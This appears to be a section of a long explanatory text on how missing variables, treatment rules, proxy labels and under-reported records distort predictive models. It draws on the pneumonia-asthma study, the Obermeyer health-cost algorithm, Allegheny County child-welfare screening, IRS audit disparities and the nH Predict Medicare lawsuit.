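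Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the example of a college that stops reading essays. Students from poor schools who write superb essays lose a chance to show their skill. The college also gains a reason to consider group membership. If fewer disadvantaged students write strong essays, a student's background now helps predict the quality of the unread essay, and the college can admit a stronger class by marking disadvantaged applicants down. It had nothing to gain from doing so when it read the essays. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove in general that adding group membership to a simplified model that ignores it raises the quality of the people admitted and lowers the disadvantaged group's share.

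This last result may well not apply to vouchers. The two authors show that it can fail if the disadvantaged group merely has lower average quality. In their counterexample, average quality is 0.182 in group *A* and 0.174 in group *D*. Group *D* has less of one valuable feature but more of another, and the simple model ignores the second. Adding group membership to that model raises group *D*'s scores. Vouchers could easily follow this pattern, since they go to people with low incomes. Leaving vouchers out of the model would still hurt the group, but a landlord who cared only about accuracy would have a reason to favour its members over others with the same credit.

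The theorem has two other limits. The paper leaves open whether it extends to linear formulas, so it doesn't strictly cover a score that adds up points. The theorem also shows only that a better model exists. A college can go back to reading essays, but a screening company that never collected voucher data can't build the better model until it gets some.

*SoK* (2023), a later review of research on fairness, interpretability and privacy, reports that simplicity and fairness conflict intrinsically in theory, but that in experiments the trade-off is complicated and depends on the data. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) examined scoring systems for a dataset of credit-card customers. It found that any system with at most nine non-zero weights and performance within 10 percent of the best achievable had to predict default more often for women than for men. This gap alone does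 not show which predictions are wrong.

### How strong a missing variable would have to be

Researchers who suspect a variable is missing but can't measure it can ask how strong it would have to be to overturn their result. The formula γδ is awkward for this because γ and δ both depend on the units of *Z*. The units are clear enough for a voucher, but a variable such as political attitudes has no natural scale.

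Cinelli and Hazlett therefore rewrite the bias in terms of partial *R*², the share of the remaining variation in one variable that another explains. Let *R*²<sub>Y</sub> be the share of the outcome's variance, left over after all the recorded features, that the missing variable would explain. Let *R*²<sub>X</sub> be the share it would explain of the variance in *X* left over after the other features. Let *s*<sub>Y</sub> and *s*<sub>X</sub> be the standard deviations of those leftovers. Then

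$$|\text{bias}|=\sqrt{\frac{R_Y^2\,R_X^2}{1-R_X^2}}\times\frac{s_Y}{s_X}.$$

The data supply *s*<sub>Y</sub> and *s*<sub>X</sub>, and the researcher has to propose values for the two shares. To sum up a result in one number, Cinelli and Hazlett define the robustness value. It is the share that a missing variable would have to explain of both leftovers to bring the estimated coefficient down to zero:

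$$RV=\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{f^4+4f^2}-f^2\right),\qquad f=\frac{|t|}{\sqrt{df}}.$$

Here *t* is the coefficient divided by its standard error, and *df* is the regression's degrees of freedom, roughly the number of observations minus the number of coefficients. Both appear in ordinary regression output. As *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) points out, a variable that explains less than the robustness value on one side can overturn the result only if it explains more than that value on the other.

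*sensemakr* (Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett), a guide to software for these calculations, uses a survey of 1,276 refugees from Darfur in Sudan. People who had been injured in attacks on their villages scored 0.097 higher on an index of support for peace. With *t* = 4.184 and *df* = 783, *f* is about 0.15 and the robustness value is 13.9 percent. Allowing for sampling error at the usual 5 percent level reduces the robustness value to 7.6 percent.

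Whether 13.9 percent is reassuring depends on what might be missing. The researchers compare it with gender, which they consider one of the main influences on who was harmed within a village. A missing variable as strong as gender would explain at most 12.5 percent of the leftover variation in attitudes and 0.9 percent of that in injury, which would cut the estimate from 0.097 to 0.075. The choice of comparison matters a great deal, because a variable only a fifth as strong as the respondent's village would reverse the sign of the estimate, although the researchers think such a variable unlikely.

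Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, extend the method from linear regression to flexible machine-learning models. The quantity of interest is now an average effect, θ, rather than a coefficient, and the estimate without the missing variable is θ<sub>s</sub>. The true value lies between

$$\theta_s-|\rho|\,C_Y C_D S\quad\text{and}\quad\theta_s+|\rho|\,C_Y C_D S.$$

*S* is a scale factor that machine learning can estimate from the data. *C*<sub>Y</sub> measures how much the missing variable would improve the prediction of the outcome, and *C*<sub>D</sub> is a similar measure for the treatment, whose effect is in question. The last factor, ρ, is the correlation between the errors that the omission causes in the two parts of the calculation. A researcher who knows nothing about ρ can set it to 1, the worst case.

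The paper's main example is eligibility for a 401(k), a tax-favoured American pension plan that workers can join only if their employer offers one. In a 1991 survey, eligible people had $19,559 more in net financial assets than others. Adjusting for income, age, education and other features reduced the difference to about $9,000 in a partly linear model and about $8,000 in a fully flexible one. The survey data lacked employers' characteristics, and some employers add their own money to workers' contributions.

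Allowing for sampling error, the robustness values were 5.4 and 4.5 percent. Chernozhukov and colleagues supposed that the missing characteristics explain as much variation in assets as three years of matching contributions at the highest rate, 5 percent of income. In the worst case, that is about 4 percent of the leftover variation in assets. By similar reasoning, they assumed about 3 percent for eligibility. In the partly linear model, this could bias the estimate by up to $4,196, but the lower confidence limit would still be $2,497. They conclude that the positive effect is fairly robust.

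All these bounds rest on a judgement of what is plausible. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) notes that the data alone cannot rule out even zero bias. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), an overview of causal inference, observes that using robustness measures usually requires judging directly how large the biases could be.

### If only the predictions matter

The bounds concern a coefficient or an average effect, so a high robustness value does not show that a screening company's score is sound. In the voucher example, the coefficient was exactly right, but the predictions for a whole group were far off.

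One ingredient does carry over. *R*²<sub>Y</sub> shows how much the missing variable would improve predictions on average. Among the 1,000 low-credit applicants, a voucher column would explain only 1.2 percent of the variance in missed rent, which sounds negligible next to the thresholds above. The relation between that figure and the error for voucher holders is

$$\text{error for holders}=\sqrt{R_Y^2\; m(1-m)\;\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

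The last fraction is 9 when voucher holders are 10 percent of applicants and 99 when they are 1 percent. In the table's 1 percent case, the voucher column would explain only 0.12 percent of the variance, but leaving it out makes predictions for holders 13.9 points too high.

Someone who wants to know about the group itself needs bounds on its risk. *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice* (2021) describes a method that Duncan and Davis published in 1953, which uses only the overall risk *m* and the group's share *p*:

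$$\max\!\left[0,\ \frac{m-(1-p)}{p}\right]\le r_1\le\min\!\left[1,\ \frac{m}{p}\right].$$

In the example, the equivalent calculation puts the risk for people without vouchers between 9.6 and 20.7 percent, which is informative. For voucher holders, it gives a range from 0 to 100 percent, because the 186 people who miss rent could include all the voucher holders or none of them.

Knowing the direction of an effect can narrow such bounds, as *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025) shows for a related problem. If the landlord is sure that a voucher doesn't raise the risk of missed rent, the holders' risk can be no higher than the average, so it lies between 0 and 18.6 percent. That range still runs from no risk to a level at which the landlord would refuse a tenant. To narrow it further, the landlord would need the payment histories of at least some voucher holders.

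## Rules that shaped the outcomes in the training records

Recorded outcomes often depend on what an institution did for people at the time. Payment histories, for example, help a landlord only if past tenants lived under the conditions the landlord wants to know about. If hospitals give one group of patients better care and fewer of them die as a result, a model trained on the hospitals' records will rate that group as low risk without accounting for the care. A hospital that then uses the model to decide who needs the care may withhold it from the group whose survival depended on it.

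### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known example comes from American research in the 1990s on predicting deaths from pneumonia. Patients at high risk of dying need a hospital bed, while those at low risk can recover at home, which costs less and is usually more comfortable. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight ways of predicting which patients would die. Their data covered 14,199 adult inpatients at 78 hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Clinical experts narrowed more than 250 recorded items to 46 features, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and a history of asthma.

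The label was whether the patient died in hospital within 60 days, and about 11 percent did. Anyone the hospital sent home or transferred counted as a survivor, even if they died later, so the label depended partly on the hospital's decisions.

The eight models included logistic regression (a weighted sum of the features, converted into a probability), a neural network with about 600 weights, and a program that learns if-then rules. Cooper and colleagues trained each on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. They measured a model's error rate as the share of deaths among the patients it rated safest, at cutoffs from the safest 10 percent to the safest 60 percent. At every cutoff, the eight error rates were within one percentage point of each other. Among the safest 30 percent, fewer than 1.5 percent died. The neural network's error rate fell little after about 3,000 training cases,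 so more records of the same kind would probably not have helped.

The asthma finding comes from a later paper, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues. Rich Caruana had also worked on the earlier study, in which the rule-learning program produced a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. Doctors would expect the opposite. The pattern in the data was real because asthmatic patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than the average patient.

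The neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. A common measure of accuracy is the AUC, the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for a randomly chosen survivor. On one pneumonia dataset, the network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression had 0.77. On the dataset of 14,199 patients, the network's AUC was only about 0.02 higher.

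The researchers nevertheless judged the networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression. The regression model also had a weight that made asthma look protective, but a person could see and change it. The researchers could have corrected how the network handled asthma, for example by retraining it without asthmatic patients, but they were more worried about similar patterns that nobody had spotted. If pregnant women with pneumonia also got aggressive treatment, a network might count pregnancy as a reason to send someone home.

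The intensive-care explanation is plausible, but Caruana and colleagues don't report how many asthmatic patients went to intensive care, and the 46 features did not include this information. They also don't mention a written policy, so the cause may have been medical habit rather than a rule in the sense used here. Alternatively, doctors may have admitted asthmatic patients with milder pneumonia, who were less likely to die anyway. In each case, a hospital's decision about a group changed the death rate that the models had to predict.

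### A correct prediction of the wrong risk

A dangerous condition can look protective in the records when patients who have it get more treatment, as these invented figures show. Suppose that without intensive care pneumonia kills 20 percent of patients with asthma and 12 percent of other patients, and that intensive care cuts these risks by 60 percent, to 8 and 4.8 percent. Suppose also that 90 percent of patients with asthma receive intensive care, but only 10 percent of the others do. Each group's recorded risk is the weighted average of its risks with and without intensive care. For patients with asthma it is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 20 = 9.2 percent, and for the others it is 11.3 percent. Asthma therefore seems to lower the risk of death by about 2 percentage points, although it raises an untreated patient's risk by 8 points.

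This error is harder to find than the landlord's, which payment records for voucher holders would have exposed. The hospital's predictions are calibrated both overall and among asthmatic patients, 9.2 percent of whom die. But if the hospital uses them to send home everyone with a predicted risk below 10 percent, it will send home the asthmatic patients, whose risk without intensive care is 20 percent.

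Cooper and colleagues knew that their data covered only people in hospital. To use the models to decide who could stay at home, they had to assume that an inpatient with a very low risk of death would also have had a very low risk at home. That assumption seems to fail for asthma.

They thought it would be unethical to test the assumption by sending patients home at random, because some severely ill people would miss the hospital care they needed. They suggested instead randomising which doctors saw the model's advice and comparing how the two groups' patients did.

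Adding a column for the missing treatment could help. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests that the model would probably show asthma as raising the risk if it were retrained with a missing feature closely correlated with asthma. In the invented example, a column for intensive care has this effect because asthmatic patients do worse than others both with intensive care (8 against 4.8 percent) and without it (20 against 12 percent).

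But the hospital would have to set the column to "no intensive care" when it scored a new patient, because it wants to know what would happen without that care. The records would also have to include enough asthmatic patients who did not receive intensive care. If every asthmatic patient had received it, the data would contain no information about their risk without it.

### One curve for each feature

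Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a generalised additive model, or GAM, a type of model that people can inspect one feature at a time. It has the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_{46}(x_{46}).$$

Here *p* is the predicted probability of death, and the left-hand side is its log-odds. Each *f* gives the amount that one feature adds to or subtracts from the log-odds at each of its values. In logistic regression every *f* is a straight line, while in a GAM it can be a curve fitted to the data.

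The program finds the curves by building many small decision trees, each using a single feature. It goes through the features in turn, and each new tree corrects some of the earlier trees' error. Caruana and colleagues repeated the process on 100 random resamples of the patients to see how much each curve varied. Their fullest version also had ten terms for pairs of features, such as age and cancer.

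The curve for age subtracts about 0.25 from the log-odds of patients under 50 and adds about 0.35 for those aged 85 or more. If a patient's risk would otherwise be 10 percent, being under 50 lowers it to about 8 percent, and being 85 or more raises it to nearly 14 percent. The model uses age only in this curve and in the pair terms.

This readability did not reduce accuracy on the pneumonia data. The AUC was 0.843 for logistic regression, 0.846 for random forests (which average many decision trees), 0.854 for the GAM and 0.857 for the version with pairs. The comparison did not include a neural network, but the abstract of the talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the new model was as accurate as the best networks of the 1990s.

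The graph for asthma showed at once that the model predicted a lower risk for patients who had it. The model also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, a pattern the 1990s researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care, but had not yet investigated.

A developer can repair such a model by deleting the asthma curve or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk, but neither repair is complete. In the invented example, deleting the curve would give asthmatic patients a risk of around 11 percent, when their untreated risk is 20 percent. Redrawing it correctly requires a figure for the untreated risk from a source other than the hospitals' records.

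Removing the asthma column and retraining, as the researchers had considered doing with the networks, might not work at all. Another of the 46 features was a count of how many of ten listed diseases a patient had, including asthma. With the columns for the other nine still in the data, a model could recover asthma by subtracting them from the count.

The graphs exposed the problem because asthma was a recorded feature and doctors knew which way its curve ought to go. A voucher that no column records has no curve to inspect. (A later section considers expert review as a test before use.)

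The age curve had small jumps at 67 and 86 that are hard to interpret. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement at around 65 may have changed people's health insurance and how readily they sought care, and that doctors may have treated patients over 85 differently. They could not rule out that the model had fitted noise.

### Jumps at round numbers

Doctors often start a treatment when a measurement passes a round number, which can change the shape of a risk curve. Suppose the untreated risk of death is 1 percent for each unit of some substance in the blood. If doctors treat everyone with 20 units or more, and treatment halves the risk, the recorded risk drops from 19 percent at 19 units to 10 percent at 20. A model trained on these records would rate a patient with 20 units as safer than a patient with 11. If doctors follow the threshold loosely, the curve has a hump instead of a sudden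 drop.

In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) looked for such marks in the old pneumonia data and in three successive versions of MIMIC, a collection of records from one American hospital. The versions contain 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 stays involving intensive care and span three decades. The researchers fitted GAMs and tested the curves for jumps and reversals. To find jumps, they checked whether a curve with the jump explained the deaths better than one with a straight line in its place. To find reversals, they searched for points where rising risk turned downwards. They ignored dips, which usually mark a healthy range.

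In the pneumonia data, after adjusting for the other recorded features, the odds of death were 20 percent lower for patients with a history of asthma, 18 percent lower for those with chronic lung disease and more than 30 percent lower for those with a history of chest pain. The risk associated with blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, also appeared to change more abruptly at about 40 mg/dL for men than for women. The researchers suggest that doctors applied a treatment threshold more strictly to men.

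Sodium is a clear example in the intensive-care data. The healthy range is 135 to 145 milliequivalents per litre. Risk rose above 145, as expected, but began to fall at 150 in all three versions of the data, and patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. In the newest version, which also recorded treatments, the change at 150 coincided with greater use of water and electrolytes.

Creatinine, another measure of kidney function, had a similar pattern. Two widely used severity scores set a creatinine threshold at 3.5 mg/dL. In the newest data, risk was highest between 3 and 5 mg/dL and then fell sharply, while the use of continuous dialysis rose steeply at 3 and again at 6. This reversal was stronger than in the previous version of the data, which Lengerich and colleagues attribute to more effective treatment. If they are right, better care for the sickest patients makes the records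 a worse guide to what would happen without that care. By contrast, the jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 smoothed out over the years, though one at 80 remained.

This evidence is stronger than the asthma story in one respect, because the treatments are in the data and change at about the same levels as the risks. It does not prove that the treatments caused the reversals. The recent records come from a single hospital, and some jumps may reflect small numbers of patients. Lengerich and colleagues say that prospective studies, which follow patients forward in time, would be needed to establish the cause.

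The same search could be useful outside medicine, but only for some rules. A benefit with a strict income limit might leave a step in a curve for missed payments, but a voucher awarded by lottery would not.

### When cost stands for need

The label in the pneumonia study was death, the outcome doctors wanted to prevent. But often the label is only a proxy for what people care about, and an institution's practices can then distort the score by affecting the proxy.

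*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people a year. The program predicted a patient's total medical costs for the following year from a year of insurance claims. Its data included diagnoses, medications and type of insurance, but not race. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients who scored at or above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

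The researchers had the program's inputs, its scores and the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. Among patients with the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

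A developer who checked the calibration of the program's cost predictions by race would have found little wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a program that predicted costs accurately had to underestimate how ill Black patients were.

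The study's best-known result is that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. These figures come from a simulation, not a model with a corrected label, and refer to patients whom the hospital would put forward automatically. Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The swap used patients' actual illnesses in the year the program was meant to predict, so the 46.5 percent measures the size of the gap rather than forecasting what a better program would achieve.

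Changing the label had a smaller but still large effect. The researchers trained new models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The highest-risk group was 14.1 percent Black when the label was total cost, and 26.7 percent Black when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The second model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, since its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs, compared with 16.5 percent for the cost model.

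Doctors' judgement made little difference to the share of enrolled patients who were Black, which was 19.2 percent. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3 percent.

### Missing variable or wrong label

Describing this failure as a lack of data on access to care explains the cause well, but it could lead a developer to the wrong repair. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) treat access as an unobserved variable and argue that anyone who models health needs without it must work out how access affects costs and how ethnicity affects access.

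Suppose two equally ill patients each need $10,000 of care, but one has trouble getting to a clinic and receives only $8,000 worth. A cost model without data on access predicts $9,000 for both. With a column for access, it correctly predicts $10,000 and $8,000, which moves the patient who already gets too little care further down the list for extra help. The column makes the hospital's decision worse because the hospital wants to find need, and the model predicts spending. A voucher column improves the landlord's decision, since the landlord wants to know what will happen with the voucher in place.

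A developer could keep the access column and score everyone as if they had good access, but that would in effect predict a different outcome. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the problem as one of label choice, which seems more useful.

The missing fact was also probably not a rule. Everyone in the study had insurance, and the type of insurance was one of the features. Obermeyer and colleagues consider explanations including transport, work and childcare, discrimination by doctors, and mistrust of the health system. They cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when assigned a Black doctor. Few of these explanations are institutional facts. In other settings, a rule could have the same effect, for example if an insurer's refusal to cover a treatment kept its cost out of the records.

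Counts of chronic conditions also depend on access to care, because a condition enters the records only after someone has diagnosed it. Black patients in the study averaged 4.31 outpatient visits a year and white patients 4.94, although the Black patients were sicker, so some of their illnesses may have gone unrecorded. Laboratory results measure illness more directly, but only for people who get tested. In the pneumonia data, patients with no recorded blood urea nitrogen had a lower predicted risk, probably because doctors seldom ordered the test for people who looked healthy. A missing test does not indicate good health in someone who can't get to a clinic.

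## Public agencies and insurers that lack the facts on which eligibility turns

Blank records are just as hard to interpret in public agencies' files. American governments often hold the medical claims of people on Medicaid, public health insurance for people with low incomes, but not those of people with private insurance. If a county's file on a parent shows no mental-health treatment, the parent may never have had any, or a private insurer may have paid for it.

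*The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness* (Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova, 2024) studies what happens when a model learns from such records. Most methods for missing data assume that the data show where the gaps are, but here a count of treatments is zero whether a person had no treatment or had treatment that went unrecorded. The electricity company's subsidy column had the same fault. In government data, the people with the fullest records tend to be those who rely most on public services.

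### Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a model that helps staff decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The writer Virginia Eubanks argued in 2018 that the tool unfairly targets low-income families because it relies on data that the county collects only on people who use public services.

Her objection could be right even if the tool makes the best possible use of its data. Suppose a county has 1,000 parents on Medicaid and 1,000 with private insurance. In each group, 100 have been treated for addiction. Ten percent of the treated parents will have a child placed in foster care, compared with 2 percent of the rest. The county can see the treatment only if Medicaid paid for it.

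A well-trained model predicts a 10 percent risk for the 100 parents with a recorded treatment and 2.4 percent for the other 1,900. If the county investigates the 5 percent with the highest predicted risk, it will select those 100 parents, all of whom are on Medicaid. With complete records, 200 parents would have a predicted risk of 10 percent, and choosing 100 of them at random would select about 50 who are on Medicaid and 50 who are not.

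The prediction for the 100 treated Medicaid parents is correct, but the 2.4 percent predicted for the 100 privately insured parents with the same history is wrong. Because the list has a fixed length, Medicaid parents fill places that would otherwise have gone to those privately insured parents.

Adding a column for type of insurance would not change the list. The model would then predict 2 percent for Medicaid parents with no recorded treatment and 2.8 percent for every privately insured parent. Those predictions would be calibrated within both groups, but the same 100 parents would still rank highest, because the column would show why some records are blank without supplying the missing treatment data.

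### How uneven records change a model

In the model that Akpinar and colleagues analyse, the outcome is an exact linear function of a person's true features,

$$Y=\alpha+\beta_1Z_1+\beta_2Z_2+\dots+\beta_dZ_d,$$

and only the first feature has gaps. The agency records *X*₁ = *ξZ*₁, where *ξ* is 1 with probability *m* and 0 otherwise. The reporting rate *m* differs between two groups, and group membership is not a feature. Most of the theory also assumes that the true features have the same distribution in both groups, so that any difference in how often the agency selects them comes from the records.

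If *Z*₁ is the only feature, the paper's proof reduces to a short formula for the coefficient that a regression on the recorded data produces:

$$\hat\beta_1=\beta_1\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Z_1)}{\mathrm{Var}(Z_1)+(1-m)\,\mathrm{E}[Z_1]^2}.$$

Here *m* is the average reporting rate across the two groups. If people have two treatments on average, with a variance of 4, and half the entries are missing, the coefficient shrinks to two-thirds of its true size. False zeros make treatment look less informative than it is.

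With several features, the coefficient on *Z*₁ still keeps its sign and shrinks further as the gaps grow, while weight moves to features that are correlated with it. Akpinar and colleagues show that this generalises omitted-variable bias. If the complete features are uncorrelated with one another, the coefficient on the *k*th of them becomes

$$\hat\beta_k=\beta_k+\beta_1\delta_k-\hat\beta_1\delta'_k.$$

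The slope δ<sub>k</sub> comes from a regression of the true *Z*₁ on *Z*<sub>k</sub>, and δ′<sub>k</sub> from a regression of the recorded *X*₁ on *Z*<sub>k</sub>. If every entry is missing, *X*₁ is always zero and the last term vanishes, which leaves the ordinary formula for omitted-variable bias. A partly filled column removes some of that bias.

The paper then models an agency that ranks people by their predictions and selects a fixed share from the top. If the features follow bell curves, the agency usually selects too few people from the group with more gaps. Setting a feature to zero tends to pull predictions closer together, so fewer of them reach a high cutoff. At high cutoffs, the agency always selects too few people from this group if no coefficient is negative and *Z*₁ has no negative correlation with the other features.

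The effect of missing data on selection can reverse if two signs of risk rarely occur together. Visits to a paediatrician and visits to an internist can both indicate poor health, but children see paediatricians and adults see internists. If the negative correlation is strong enough, gaps in one feature can cause an agency to select too many people from the group with more gaps.

### Experiments with deliberate gaps

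Akpinar and colleagues tested the theory on public datasets, including census records of 195,665 Californians and the COMPAS data, which cover 7,214 criminal defendants. They generated artificial outcomes that fitted a linear formula exactly, then replaced up to 90 percent of one group's values for a feature with zeros. Doing this to education or working hours in the census data, or to previous convictions in the COMPAS data, lowered that group's share of the highest predictions. The correlations between features are real, but the outcomes and the gaps are artificial, so the experiments can't show how large the effect is in an actual agency.

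Another experiment imitated Hello Baby, a separate Allegheny County model that predicts which newborns the authorities will remove from their families within three years. The researchers used records of 39,365 births, with 51 features, from a US county that the paper does not name. About 28 percent of the mothers were on Medicaid. The researchers trained one model on the original records and another after setting the behavioural-health features to zero for mothers who were not on Medicaid.

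When the models flagged less than 10 percent of all families, the second model flagged Medicaid families about 10 percent more often than the first. It also flagged Black families somewhat more often, probably because Black mothers in the county were more likely to be on Medicaid. The full effect of uneven records could be larger, since the original data already lacked records of some private treatment.

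This supports Eubanks's argument about the direction of the error, but it does not measure the Allegheny screening tool. Hello Baby offers families voluntary help, so an extra flag may benefit them, whereas a flag from a screening tool can lead to an investigation. The label is an agency's decision to remove a child, so if agencies watch families on public programmes more closely, some of the difference could be in the outcomes as well as the features.

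### Repairs that need the missing reporting rate

Dropping the incomplete feature is the obvious repair, but it can skew selection in other ways. In the birth data, it reversed the gap between Medicaid families and others but considerably increased the selection of Black families when the model flagged fewer than about 7 percent of all families. In the census data, dropping working hours led the model to select too many women for high predicted income, because it could no longer account for women working 35.4 hours a week on average and men 40.1.

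Replacing every zero with an estimate from the other features also worked poorly. Many defendants in the COMPAS data really had no previous convictions, and the method assigned them some anyway. The group with missing data went from too few selections to too many.

Akpinar and colleagues also tried training only on people whose entry was not zero. This recovered the correct coefficients but widened the gap in selection. As with vouchers, correct coefficients did not produce correct predictions, because the model put its full weight on previous convictions even though the entry was still blank for many of the people it scored. A model trained on the incomplete data had at least learned to rely more on correlated features.

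The paper's own method therefore corrects training and scoring separately. Let *L* be the training error for one person. Averaged over the chance that the entry goes missing,

$$L(\text{recorded})=m\,L(\text{true})+(1-m)\,L(\text{zero}),$$

where *L*(zero) is the error with the entry set to zero. A developer who knows *m* can solve this for the error on the true data, which nobody can observe directly:

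$$L(\text{true})=\frac{L(\text{recorded})-(1-m)\,L(\text{zero})}{m}.$$

Training on this corrected error recovers the right formula if there are enough data. When the developer then scores a new person whose entry is zero, the best fixed substitute is the average true value among people with a recorded zero:

$$\mathrm{E}[Z_1\mid X_1=0]=\frac{(1/m-1)\,\mathrm{E}[X_1]}{P(X_1=0)}.$$

If the agency records half of all entries, the average recorded value is 1, and 60 percent of the records are zero, then this comes to 1.67. Doing both steps separately for each group considerably reduced the selection gaps in the COMPAS experiment, with no visible loss of accuracy.

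The method needs the reporting rate in each group, and the group-specific version also needs each person's group. A developer could get the reporting rate from an outside source, such as a private insurer's claims. Otherwise the developer has to estimate it from the incomplete data, assuming that entries go missing at random within each group. Both formulas divide by the reporting rate, *m*, so they are useless if the agency sees none of a group's private care. The researchers leave trials in real public agencies to future work.

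### Tax audits and where a child lives

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, also has to judge claims that depend on facts it mostly cannot see. The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) supplements the earnings of low-paid workers and is much larger for those with children. It is refundable, so if the credit exceeds the tax a person owes, the government pays them the difference.

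To claim for a child, a taxpayer must generally be the child's parent, step-parent, foster parent, grandparent or another close relative, and the child must have lived with them for more than half the year. The child must also meet an age limit unless permanently disabled. The IRS receives wage reports from employers, and it can look for evidence of a relationship in birth records and child-support orders. But it receives no report of where each child lived. If it doubts a claim, it has to ask the family for proof, such as letters from a school or doctor.

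Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it did not use race to select returns. The researchers had access to 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mostly from 2014, according to the Star Tribune's *Black Americans are much more likely to face tax audits, study finds*.

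The estimate is a range because tax forms do not record race, so the researchers had to infer how likely each taxpayer was to be Black and work out limits on the true gap. *Racial Disparities in IRS Audits*, on the tax-law blog Procedurally Taxing, gives the gap in the study's 2023 version as 0.81 to 1.24 percentage points. Combined with the ratios, this implies that the IRS audited roughly 1.2 to 1.6 percent of Black taxpayers and 0.3 to 0.4 percent of other taxpayers.

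Such limits are a sensible response to missing data on race. *Bias Delayed*, a study of health care, found that patients' race and ethnicity were often recorded late and that the delays changed estimates of disparities, especially for individual states and medical practices. Standard methods of filling in missing race data did little to help.

Black taxpayers made 21 percent of EITC claims but were the subject of 43 percent of EITC audits, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Looking for Tax Money in All the Wrong Places*. Those shares imply that a Black claimant was about 2.8 times as likely to be audited as a non-Black claimant. Black taxpayers are more likely to be poor, so more of them might claim this credit, which attracts audits, but that cannot fully explain why they are audited more often.

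Missing facts could account for some of this. If Black children more often live with a grandparent or move between households, for instance, the records would confirm fewer of their families' valid claims. The IRS would then have more reason to doubt those claims.

But Elzayn and colleagues attribute the gap among EITC claimants largely to a policy of looking for overclaimed refundable credits ahead of other kinds of underpayment. They simulated a system that instead looked for the largest total of underreported tax while auditing the same number of EITC claimants. A smaller share of the people it audited were Black, and it detected more noncompliance. Each audit cost more, though, because the system examined business income and deductions more often and children's eligibility less often.

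Changing the target gave the IRS no new information about where any child lived, so better information about eligibility cannot explain the improvement. The case is therefore more like the hospital program that predicted cost when doctors wanted to find illness than the tenant score that omitted vouchers. To measure the effect of missing facts, a researcher would have to add reliable residence records and keep the old target. The choice of target and the missing facts are also connected, because a policy of pursuing refundable credits directs audits towards the facts that the IRS is least able to check.

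### Predicted stays and Medicare's coverage rules

The plaintiffs in the nH Predict lawsuit accuse an insurer of using a prediction instead of applying an eligibility rule. Medicare is the US public health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Many people on Medicare get their benefits from a private insurer through a Medicare Advantage plan.

Medicare can cover up to 100 days in a skilled nursing facility for each spell of illness, provided the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day, so continued coverage on a given day depends on the patient's condition and needs. nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care by comparing them with earlier patients. It came from naviHealth, which the UnitedHealth group bought in 2020.

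Families of patients sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, accusing its insurance arm, UnitedHealthcare, of using a flawed AI program to deny care to older members. Payerchin reported that month in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* that the proposed class could include thousands of people in 21 states. The plaintiffs allege that the insurer stopped paying in line with the program's predictions, even when patients' own doctors judged that they needed more care, but no court has decided whether this is true.

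If it is true, even a good predictor could have caused wrongful denials. Suppose 100 patients have identical records on arrival, but half will need 10 days of skilled care and half will need 24. A well-trained model would predict the average, 17 days, for all of them. An insurer that stops paying after 17 days cuts off 50 patients a week too early. An assessment on day 17 would identify those patients, because the other 50 would no longer need care, but a prediction based on their arrival records could not.

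Past decisions could also have distorted the data, as in the pneumonia records. If insurers had ended some stays while patients still needed care, the recorded lengths would understate how long those patients needed care. Whether this happened with nH Predict is not publicly known.

UnitedHealth replied in 2023 that it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It described the tool as a guide for informing families and care providers about what support a patient may need, and said that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. The dispute is therefore largely about how staff used its predictions. The federal agency that runs Medicare advised insurers in February 2024 that they may use an algorithm to help predict a length of stay, but may not end this kind of care based on the prediction alone.

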